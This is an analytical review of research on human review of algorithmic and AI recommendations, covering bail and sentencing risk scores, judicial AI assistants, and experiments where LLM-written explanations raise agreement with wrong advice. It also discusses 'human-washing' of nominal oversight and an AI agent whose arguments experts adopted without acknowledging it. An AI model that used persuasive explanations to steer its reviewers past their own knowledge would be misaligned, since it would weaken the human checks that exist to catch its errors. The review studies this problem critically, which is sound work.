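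Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court officer would phone a judge and describe the case. The officer could mention whether the defendant's risk level was low, moderate or high, and the judge decided on bail within a few minutes. In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Risk was still calculated the same way. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

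The law recommended release without money bail for the low and moderate groups, which made up about 90% of cases, but judges had been granting it in only 32% of all cases. Albright compared these groups with the high-risk group, for which the law made no recommendation. Across about 131,000 cases, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points in the low and moderate groups relative to the high-risk group, from a base of 31%.

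Part of that rise might still have come from new information, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. To estimate how often judges had already been using the level, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. At that boundary, being rated low rather than moderate risk raised the chance of release without money bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. The earlier effect was 80% as large as the later one, which suggests that judges had already been using the level in about 80% of cases.

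Albright then used this figure to correct the results at the boundary between moderate and high risk, where the recommendation does change. The recommendation alone raised release without money bail there by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, a 30–40% increase from a base of 16%. The correction assumes that the judges who had ignored the risk level would react to it much as the others did.

A simpler check that doesn't rely on that assumption uses defendants who faced only a minor charge and had no risk factors. Judges hardly need a score to see that these defendants are low-risk, yet release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for them too, from 66%.

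### Blame or anchoring?

Albright proposes that the recommendation changed who would take the blame for a mistake. People can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge detains someone who would have behaved well, because nobody observes what that person would have done if released, which is also why researchers face the selective labels problem. Judges who worry about criticism therefore have a reason to be harsh. When the state recommends release, they can say they followed the recommendation, so they take less blame if the outcome is bad.

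An example with invented numbers shows how this works. A judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of committing a crime or missing court if released without money bail, and rates the blame for releasing someone who does so at 10. The expected blame for release is 0.2 × 10 = 2. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, and the judge rates the blame for that at 3, so the expected blame for setting bail is 1.5. The judge therefore sets money bail. If a recommendation to release reduces the blame for a bad outcome from 10 to 6, the expected blame for release falls to 1.2, and the judge releases the defendant while still thinking the risk is 20%.

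Anchoring would instead change the judge's estimate, perhaps from 20% to 14%, because "release" was already in the judge's mind. The distinction matters because fear of blame can change a person's decision even when they see the case clearly. In the benefits office, an officer who refuses the late claim can point to "refuse, section 12", but an officer who allows it has no such defense if an auditor objects, even if both believe that three weeks in hospital excuse the delay. Telling officers how accurate the software is wouldn't protect the officer who allows the claim.

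The Kentucky data are consistent with the blame explanation but don't prove it. Albright tests it against only one alternative, that recommendations matter because they convey predictions. Anchoring, respect for the legislature that made the recommendation, or reluctance to give a reason for departing from it would also lead to more releases in the low- and moderate-risk groups and no change in the high-risk group. Albright does cite cases in which blame seems to have mattered. In Milwaukee, for example, a prosecutor faced calls for removal partly because the low bail set for a person who later killed someone was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

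A better test would change how much blame judges can expect while keeping the recommendation the same, and elections come close to doing this. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that judges in competitive partisan elections are much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that they return to normal soon afterwards. Anchoring shouldn't depend on the date of an election. But judges who want to look tough before a vote would also detain more of these defendants, with or without a recommendation. The blame explanation would be more convincing if the same judges also became more willing to follow recommendations to release.

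### Virginia, and what judges do when they override

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied sentencing in Virginia, where a risk assessment identified convicted people who could safely avoid prison or serve less time. In a 2019 version of the paper, they reported that judges responded by giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower scores. But judges often departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, and they appeared to use the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

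Some of the departures may reflect aims other than preventing crime. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, a defendant's age, marital status and employment predicted departures towards leniency. A judge who is lenient with a defendant for being young may be making a moral choice rather than misjudging the risk. Race also predicted departures, towards longer sentences for Black defendants, and these are much harder to defend.

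In an earlier brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Doleac reported that the reforms in both Virginia and Kentucky had little or no effect on how many low-risk people went to jail. This is compatible with Albright's results, because she measured the first bail decision, and some defendants who face money bail pay it and go home. Releasing them without bail saves them money but doesn't reduce the number of people in jail.

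The selective labels problem also makes it hard to tell whether judges are right when they override a recommendation. Without randomised recommendations, researchers need another solution. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened to imprisoned people by assuming that they would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. This assumption is risky because a judge may have imprisoned someone for a good reason that doesn't appear in the score.

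A stronger method uses differences between judges. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and one judge releases 90% of defendants while another releases 70%. Their caseloads are alike on average, so researchers can use the behaviour of the extra people the lenient judge releases to estimate what would have happened if the strict judge had released more. The method provides no direct evidence about the people whom even the most lenient judge detains, so researchers have to try out different assumptions about them.

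Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed methods for evaluating judges' overrides of an algorithm in bail cases. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than chance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a later version of the paper, which used a sample of 62 judges and examined how the successful ones differed from the rest. The successful judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult or people whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The unsuccessful judges were more likely to detain people with out-of-state addresses, which do little to predict misconduct.

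In Dane County, by contrast, the judge imposed needless bail less often than the algorithm would have. The two courts used different tools, and one judge is a tiny sample, so there is no reason to expect a general answer about whether overrides help. An institution would have to study its own overrides to learn whether they help there.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges and that the evidence should calm fears of automation bias. Their conclusion holds for the Wisconsin trial and for Virginia but is harder to reconcile with Kentucky, where a recommendation that contained almost no new information had a large effect. These studies also concern simple points systems that use facts a judge can usually find in the file. A language model that writes a page of reasons for a ruling could affect judges quite differently.

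### When the score is wrong

Real institutions don't deliberately put errors in their recommendations, so researchers have to rely on accidental ones. Albright describes a 2012 study in which Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl used mistakes in the calculation of recommended sentences. When a mistake made the recommendation too high or too low, judges' sentences moved in the same direction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list this as evidence of anchoring, but it could equally be evidence that judges reasonably trusted the recommendations or that following an official figure protected them from blame.

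Screeners at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, coped better with faulty scores. They use a statistical model's risk score to help decide which reports the county should investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to display some incorrect scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. The screeners also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could judge the risk independently of the model. A judge who receives only a final score has less basis for questioning it.

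Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills later ran a randomised experiment that gave caseworkers access to a risk score for only some child-protection decisions. When caseworkers had access to the score, fewer children went on to need hospital treatment for injuries. Hospitals record injuries whether or not a caseworker opens an investigation, so this outcome largely avoids the selective labels problem. The experiment provides the clearest evidence in these field studies that a score can improve results while people keep the final decision.

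### An assistant for Pakistan's judges

The largest experiment with judges tested a different kind of tool, a language-model assistant called JudgeGPT that draws on Pakistan's statutes and court rulings. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built the assistant with Pakistan's judiciary and randomised 1,559 trial judges into three groups. One received the assistant and training in how to use it, another received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course.

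Districts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeal rates fell slightly. Judges mostly used the assistant to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting.

These results don't show whether judges defer to a machine's proposed ruling, because the experiment didn't give them one to accept or reject. Judges do appear to have delegated some of their work to the assistant. The opinions of judges with access to it contained more text that a classifier identified as AI-generated, and the chat logs show that targeted training led judges to use it more for improving and summarising text and less for writing whole texts. Appeals are also a limited check on quality, because they can reveal a bad ruling only if the losing party has the money and the will to contest it.

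### What the public thinks of a human signature

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that public criticism would push institutions to take review more seriously when reviewers add little to a machine's recommendation. In two experiments, 7,651 participants read about decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Some were told that a person had made the decision, some that an algorithm had, and some that a person had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say.

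Participants considered the algorithm less fair than the person. Adding a human reviewer closed the gap, even when the reviewer barely examined the recommendation. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed automated process look legitimate. In the benefits office, claimants might consider the procedure fair because an officer signs each refusal, even if the officer never opens the hospital letter. The office would then save time by reviewing claims superficially, and lose little public trust.

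## Do explanations help reviewers catch wrong recommendations?

An officer can review a recommendation more thoroughly before signing if the system gives its reasons. Suppose the software recommends refusing the late claim because it arrived on day 41 and section 12 allows only 30 days. An officer who knows about the hospital stay can see that these reasons ignore it. If the software said only "refuse", the officer would have much less to check.

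For explanations to help in this way, they have to lower agreement with wrong recommendations without lowering agreement with right ones. Overall accuracy is a poor test of this. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are right, then on a yes/no question

change in accuracy = p × (change in agreement with right recommendations) − (1 − p) × (change in agreement with wrong recommendations)

Suppose the software is right on 800 of 1,000 claims, and explanations make officers 5 percentage points more likely to agree with any recommendation, right or wrong. Officers then decide 40 more claims correctly among the 800 where the software is right, and 10 fewer among the 200 where it is wrong. Accuracy rises by 3 points, but the officers catch fewer of the software's mistakes, even though they are there to catch them. If explanations led officers to agree with every recommendation, the office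 could get the same accuracy without the officers.

Explanations can also make reviewers more suspicious of the AI without helping them tell when it is wrong. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment by Maria De-Arteaga and co-authors in which some explanations highlighted gender and others highlighted features relevant to the task. Participants overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others.

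### More agreement, same accuracy

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies with discouraging results. In a 2021 experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, people who saw a model's predictions became no more accurate when they also saw explanations. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations often add nothing to the benefit of the prediction itself. The explanations in these studies mostly listed rules or important features. Marusich and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations written in prose by a language model would help more.

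Their 320 online participants read a table of facts about a person and predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group got no explanation. The other groups also read an explanation that the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each answer, participants learned whether they had been right, so they could notice how often the model made mistakes.

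People who read neutral explanations followed the model significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction. Persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect. Extremely persuasive ones had less effect, perhaps because their exaggerated language put readers off. Accuracy did not measurably change in any group.

Marusich and colleagues found that the extra agreement was largely with wrong predictions. They had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. But even an equal rise in agreement with right and wrong predictions would have been hard to detect from accuracy alone. If a model is right 70% of the time, a rise of 5 percentage points in both kinds of agreement adds only 2 points of accuracy. People may therefore have become worse at catching errors even in an experiment that finds no change in accuracy.

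### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared several kinds of explanation on the same task. They asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether photographs of skin showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images, both with and without an AI's help. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right on ten and wrong on two.

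Every participant saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, and a quarter saw nothing more. The others also saw a heat map of the regions that contributed to the prediction, similar images with the same label as the prediction, or an explanation written by the language model GPT-4V. A separate image classifier made the predictions, and GPT-4V wrote reasons for whatever the classifier predicted.

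The table shows how far accuracy moved from the level that people reached without the AI, in percentage points.

| Shown to lay people | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The kinds of explanation that helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong. For each point people gained from correct predictions, they lost about 1.6 or 1.7 points from wrong ones, whatever they were shown. The explanations seem to have changed how often people followed the AI but not how well they judged when to follow it.

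On their own, people were right about 70% of the time. If that rate was similar for both sets of images, wrong advice had about 70 right answers in every 100 to overturn, while right advice had only about 30 errors to correct. The larger losses therefore don't show that people found wrong advice more convincing than right advice. The comparison between explanations is more informative. Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation raised agreement with right predictions by 4.8 points and with wrong ones by 6.5 points, so it didn't help people catch the wrong ones.

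The written explanation still produced the largest rise in overall accuracy, because the AI was right on ten of the 12 images. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate system, the written explanation would keep its advantage over the bare prediction as long as the system was right more than about 58% of the time. However, Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the four displays. The extra harm from written explanations of wrong predictions was only narrowly statistically significant, and that result is based on just two wrong predictions per person, or roughly 300 decisions for each display.

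People who can use explanations to catch errors should at least trust bad explanations less. In one study, three dermatologists rated an AI's explanations for correctness and for how well they supported a diagnosis. When the AI was right, lay people trusted written explanations more than heat maps or similar images, and the difference was most noticeable among explanations the dermatologists had rated poorly.

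In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation was that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, and this mole was somewhat irregular, so a lay reader had no obvious falsehood to catch. Xu and colleagues report that the written explanations rarely invented clinical signs but often relied on signs that were unclear or only partly present. People's confidence was also a poorer guide to whether they were right when they saw wrong predictions with written explanations.

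*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a new title, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The main accuracy figures did not change from the preprint, judging by those in DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

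### Did the physicians resist?

The same researchers gave a harder task to 153 primary care physicians, who looked at a photograph and typed up to three possible diagnoses instead of choosing between two answers. The photographs covered four main skin diseases and 30 other common conditions. The AI was correct about 79% of the time, and its explanations took the same forms as in the experiment with lay people.

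The physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without the AI, and this rose by 21.5 points with it. The gain was 25.8 points when the AI gave only its prediction and 17.7 points when it added a written explanation. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that clinicians did best when the AI gave no explanation, but the 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant.

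When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed under any display. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's errors, and Xu told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it. But the physicians' accuracy started at 11.5%, so it had very little room to fall. A physician whose own diagnosis was wrong could switch to the AI's wrong diagnosis without becoming less accurate, and most physicians could have done this in most cases. To show resistance, researchers would need to count how often physicians typed the AI's wrong diagnosis.

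There is some better evidence that expertise helps, since medical students who attempted the same task relied on the AI more than the physicians did. Written explanations also helped the physicians judge how likely they were to be right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without the AI, and the explanations still helped in this way when the AI was wrong. This matters because a physician who recognizes when they may be wrong can refer the patient to a specialist.

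Expertise may protect people less when a question has no single right answer. *Who's Aligned to Whom*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analysed data with an AI agent. For each of four choices about the analysis, the agent made the best honest case for one of two defensible options, selected by a coin flip. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time. When they later had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

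Both options were defensible, so these specialists weren't making errors. The agent always argued for its option, so we can't separate the effect of its arguments from the effect of its recommendation in this trial. The trial does show that an institution can't rely on experts' own accounts to find out how much a machine influenced them.

### Does it matter whether the AI goes first?

The dermatology experiments also varied when participants saw the AI's output. Half of them judged each image without it and then again with it. The others saw the output from the start, made a decision, and then reconsidered it with the output hidden.

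In the first round, participants who saw the AI's output were more accurate, as expected, since only they had its help. By the second round, both groups had seen the same information, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. The estimated difference was half a point among lay people and two points among physicians, but the estimate for physicians is imprecise and compatible with a difference of up to nine points.

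Xu and colleagues nevertheless argue strongly for having people decide first. Their main evidence is the share of participants they call *deferential*, who gave no right answers on images where the AI was wrong. Among lay people, this share was on average 8.4 percentage points higher when the AI went first, but this difference was not statistically significant. The largest increase among physicians was 19 percentage points, in the group with written explanations. Columbia DBMI quotes Xu as saying that written explanations shown first produced particularly strong deference, even in physicians.

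The experiment divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of display and order, or about 19 in each, so the increase of 19 points amounts to only about four people.

The study's definition of deference is also a problem because it can include people who ignored the AI. Physicians counted as deferential if they missed every image on which the AI was wrong, and each saw only about two or three of these. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a roughly 70% to 80% chance of missing them all. The measure is more meaningful for lay people, who were much more accurate on their own. But the definition still partly explains why deferential lay people had lower unaided accuracy (65.8%, against 72.5% for the rest), since people who know less are more likely to miss both images the AI got wrong, whether or not they see its answer.

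According to the preprint's abstract, showing the AI first led to worse outcomes in both groups when the AI was wrong. The rise in deference only weakly supports this claim, and the similar overall accuracy gives no sign of a large effect.

### Rejecting ideas that nobody can check

In medical experiments, researchers can usually find out which diagnosis was right. Many institutional decisions have no right answer to check against, and explanations may influence them more. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied such decisions with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. In the first stage of its 2024 health equity competition, screeners decided whether each proposal was good enough to advance. They could check some of the criteria against facts, while others called for personal judgment.

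The researchers recruited 72 experts and 156 community screeners to evaluate 48 real proposals. Each person worked under two of three conditions: alone, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, or with both the recommendation and GPT-4's reasons for it. Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal when they saw GPT-4's recommendation, with or without reasons, than when they worked alone.

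Adding reasons made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended a pass or when it recommended failure on factual grounds. When it recommended failure on subjective grounds, screeners followed it 12 points more often if they could read its reasons. This held for both experts and non-experts. Screeners can check a factual objection, such as a missing prototype, with or without an explanation. An objection that the idea isn't original enough is much harder to check, and screeners may have little to weigh against a confident explanation.

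The benefits office makes both kinds of decision. An officer can count the days between two dates, so a written explanation of the delay may have little influence. Whether three weeks in hospital are a good enough excuse is a matter of judgment, and a fluent paragraph against the claimant could have much more influence there.

Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse clicks. Screeners who clicked more on recommendations to fail a proposal on factual grounds were more likely to override them, especially when the recommendations came with reasons. Some may have found mistakes by looking closely, while others may have disagreed from the start and looked for grounds to justify it, so the clicks don't show that closer reading improves decisions.

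A later conference paper by the same team, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), analysed 3,002 screening decisions. Screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. Both groups with AI made better decisions than people working alone, but the group given explanations did no better than the group given only recommendations. The team also found signs that explanations led screeners to reject more proposals that were unconventional and had high potential.

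A newer version of the research is less favourable to explanations. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that it found recommendations improved decisions when given alone, but not when given with reasons. Screeners who read reasons were particularly likely to reject proposals that an independent panel of experts would have advanced. The panel's opinion provides a standard independent of both the screeners and GPT-4, though it doesn't establish which projects would have succeeded.

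### Knowing something the machine doesn't

An officer who has read the hospital letter knows something that the rule component has not taken into account. Such knowledge is perhaps the best reason to keep a person in charge, and explanations should help by showing what the machine has left out. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*.

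Their 752 participants acted as hiring managers. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, saw ratings of each candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which the AI still lacked, and the researchers told them so. This rating had the most weight in the formula that determined the right answer. The researchers designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people without the personality rating but less accurate than people with it.

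In every round, participants decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. They earned money for each correct decision. One group saw only the recommendation. The others also read a short or a long account of the reasoning that led to it. Models like Gemini reason in writing before they answer, and many products show users an edited version of this text.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with AI, same information | Agreement with AI, extra rating | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating |
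|---|---|---|---|
| none | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| short | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| long | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People in all three groups used the extra rating and became more accurate. But those who had read the AI's reasoning agreed with the AI about 4 points more often than those who hadn't, even though they knew it lacked the most important fact. Long reasoning had no more effect on agreement than short reasoning.

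The last column probably exaggerates the harm a little. Chen and colleagues report that reading the AI's reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the early rounds, when relying on the AI was a good idea. Because these people started higher, they had less to gain later. Their higher agreement with the AI in the later rounds is more direct evidence that the reasoning made them rely less on what they knew.

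The participants committed to a decision before they saw the AI's answer. The AI's reasons can therefore persuade people even when its recommendation had no influence on their first judgment. The experiment may not show the effect of unedited reasoning, because the researchers rewrote Gemini's text into one or three lines of argument that all led to its recommendation. Unedited reasoning might contain more false starts and doubts, which could make readers more careful.

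### Step-by-step reasoning and ranked lists

Other results are more encouraging. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review of studies with clinicians, 23 of 34 studies found a positive effect on decision-making, though only six studies in the review assessed safety. The form of the explanation may also matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three forms of advice from GPT-4 in an experiment with 101 American radiologists.

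Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. Another saw GPT-4's standard answer, which gave a diagnosis with little or no reasoning. A third saw a *differential diagnosis*, here a ranked list of five possibilities with a short argument about each. The fourth read step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis.

Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of the group without AI, 7.2 points higher than the group with the standard answer and 9.7 points higher than the group with the list. Spitzer and colleagues say this is because the reasoning helped physicians recognise and correct GPT-4's mistakes. The data on how often the radiologists followed GPT-4's advice only partly support that explanation.

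| Form of advice | Cases where GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | Followed when diagnosis and explanation were right | Followed when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard answer | 15 of 20 | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| ranked list | 13 of 20 | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Radiologists rejected wrong advice far more often with step-by-step reasoning than with the ranked list. But when the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, they agreed with the AI about as often with the reasoning as with the standard answer. In the dermatology study, by contrast, written explanations made lay people more likely to agree with wrong recommendations.

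Part of the step-by-step group's advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 gave one more correct diagnosis in 20 cases when asked to reason step by step than when asked for a standard answer, which could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points between the two groups. The step-by-step group still did better after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right. But they found no significant benefit when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in all three forms. Radiologists with AI got about 90% or more of those cases right, so GPT-4 had probably been right on most of them, which makes them a weak test of how people handle its errors.

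The result for the ranked list is surprising, since doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. The 80% figure comes from at most seven cases. The forms of advice were also not all wrong about the same patients, so some of the list's mistakes may have been harder to spot.

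## Why do explanations of wrong recommendations persuade, and when do explanations help?

People often judge an answer by how well someone explains it. This can work with human advisers, because a person who isn't sure tends to hesitate and hedge. But a language model can write equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, built a mathematical model based on this difference and tested it on 257 medical students in China.

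Each student read descriptions of 15 patients. For each patient, students divided 100 points among five drugs, only one of which was right, according to how likely they thought each was to be the right one. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and divided the points again. GPT-4o answered 73.4% of the questions in the test bank correctly, while the students answered 61.7% correctly when working alone on questions from the same bank. Students read in the instructions that the AI was right more than 70% of the time. Half of them also read the AI's reasons for its advice.

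The experiment produced 3,855 decisions. The table shows the average share of points that students finally gave to the right drug.

| | No explanation | Explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

Explanations of wrong advice hurt students who had started with the right answer. These students gave the right drug 35.7% of their points when wrong advice came without an explanation and 21.3% when it came with one. Explanations of right advice helped students who had started with a wrong answer by about as much, raising the right drug's share of their points from 74.6% to 88.4%.

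Within each group, half of the students saw a single recommendation and half saw GPT-4o's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. Explanations of wrong advice reduced performance by 6.6 points when the advice included probabilities and by 3.1 points when it didn't, although Khanna and colleagues had expected the probabilities to make students more cautious. The 3.1-point drop was not statistically significant, and the difference between the two drops is uncertain because it is only about as large as its standard error.

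When the AI was wrong, though, students who saw probabilities gave the right drug more of their points than students who saw a single recommendation. The shares were 11.6% and 7.3% among students who read explanations, and 18.2% and 10.4% among those who didn't. The probabilities seem to have offered some protection against wrong advice, and the explanations removed part of it. Some of that protection may have come from the second drug on the screen, which could be the right one.

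### The weight of a good explanation

The model starts from an ideal reasoner who knows how accurate the AI is and whose own errors are independent of the AI's. It then adds a term for the explanation. With only two options, A and B, and an AI that recommends B, it comes to this:

new odds of B = old odds of B × [μ / (1 − μ)] × exp(λ·q)

Here μ is the AI's accuracy, *q* is how good the explanation seems to the reader, from 0 to 1, and λ is how strongly the reader responds to that quality. The last term equals 1 if the reader ignores the explanation, and it grows as the explanation seems better.

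An ideal reasoner would include such a term only if good explanations accompanied right answers more often than wrong ones. Khanna and colleagues assume that they don't, because in their model the explanation *e* depends on the AI's answer *x* and not on the right answer θ, so that Pr(e | x, θ) = Pr(e | x). The extra weight then moves readers towards the recommendation just as strongly when it is wrong as when it is right.

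Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 60% chance that A is right and a 40% chance that B is right, and the AI recommends B. The doctor's odds of B are 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. If the AI is right 73% of the time, its recommendation should multiply those odds by 0.73 / 0.27, or 2.70, which gives 1.80. The doctor should now think there is a 64% chance that B is right.

To see how far the students departed from this, Khanna and colleagues calculated how accurate the AI would have to be to justify the students' shifts. For wrong advice with an explanation, the required accuracy averaged 79.2%. A doctor who treated the AI as that accurate would multiply the odds by 3.81, and the chance of A would fall to 28%. The extra weight, exp(λ·q), is 3.81 / 2.70, or about 1.4.

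The explanation accounts for only about half of those extra 8 points. Students who saw wrong advice without an explanation already shifted their beliefs as if the AI were 75.8% accurate, which would lower the doctor's belief in A to 32%.

When the AI was right, the implied accuracy was 83.9% without an explanation and 88.2% with one. Measured in odds, explanations increased the weight students gave to right advice by a factor of about 1.43 and to wrong advice by a factor of about 1.22. The difference between these factors is within sampling error, so explanations may be equally persuasive for right and wrong advice, but the results can't confirm it. The students also gave the AI more weight than its record justified, whereas the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study gave their model too little. One possible reason is that the students had less knowledge to draw on than the AI did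 and had read that it was usually right.

### True statements in support of a wrong answer

An accurate explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong recommendation. In a study of chest X-rays, *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that explanations helped people when the explanations were as correct or incorrect as the AI's advice. Correct explanations of wrong advice misled people into agreeing with it. For example, the reasons given for refusing a late claim can all be true even if the claimant's hospital stay should have excused the delay.

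Vague explanations can also persuade, perhaps because they contain little that a reader could disprove. In the dermatology study described above, lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to Zewe.

An explanation can also raise confidence without improving decisions. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 students visual puzzles in which they had to work out the missing picture in a pattern. Students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed after they saw the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

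### How accurate does the AI have to be?

Explanations that strengthen agreement with all recommendations are still useful if enough of the recommendations are right. Let *g* be the gain in accuracy when the AI is right and *h* the loss when it is wrong. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the gain and the loss cancel when p × g = (1 − p) × h, so

break-even accuracy = h / (g + h)

Below this accuracy, explanations do more harm than good, assuming that both kinds of error are equally serious. In Khanna and colleagues' main results, the threshold is 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9), or about 44%. The AI was 73% accurate, which is why explanations raised overall accuracy by 3.3 points.

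| Readers | Gain when AI right | Loss when AI wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| medical students, all | 6.3 | 4.9 | 44% |
| medical students, single recommendation | 6.6 | 3.1 | 32% |
| medical students, with probabilities | 6.0 | 6.6 | 52% |
| medical students, competent but unsure | 3.6 | 12.4 | 78% |
| lay people judging moles | 4.8 | 6.5 | 58% |

The last row compares written explanations with predictions alone in the study by Xu and colleagues. All these thresholds are rough. The 44% could be as low as 19% or as high as 62% at the extremes of the confidence intervals for the gain and the loss.

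The "competent but unsure" students gave more accurate first answers than most but spread their points widely. By these figures, explanations made them slightly less accurate overall, because their break-even was above the AI's accuracy. Students with little competence and high confidence had a break-even of only 20%. Khanna and colleagues' comparison was exploratory, so it needs repeating before anyone designs a system around it.

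They nevertheless conclude that giving explanations only to less competent readers would beat giving them to everyone, with a gain of 4.7 points instead of 3.3. Their numbers don't support this, because the 4.7 points apply only to the half of readers who would receive explanations. Averaged over all readers, the gain is about 2.3 points, less than the gain from giving everyone explanations. Their proposal to show explanations only when the AI is very confident has the same problem, since it would apply to only 52% of cases. The AI was right in 74.4% of those cases, hardly more than its overall 73.4%, so its confidence was little help in identifying its mistakes.

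### Why conflict cases may fall below the threshold

An accurate system can be right only 44% or 58% of the time in conflict cases, though few institutions would use software with that overall accuracy. As the first section showed, when two equally accurate sources disagree on a yes/no question, each is right half the time, however accurate they are overall.

Suppose the benefits office explains only one of the two outputs in such cases. If that output is right 50% of the time, the explanation would raise accuracy by about 0.7 points based on the medical students' figures, but lower it by about 0.9 based on the lay people's. The choice of output matters more when one source is more accurate than the other. If the sources are 95% and 85% accurate and err independently, the weaker one is right in only 23% of disagreements. Explaining its output would lower accuracy by 2.3 points based on the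 students' figures and 3.9 based on the lay people's.

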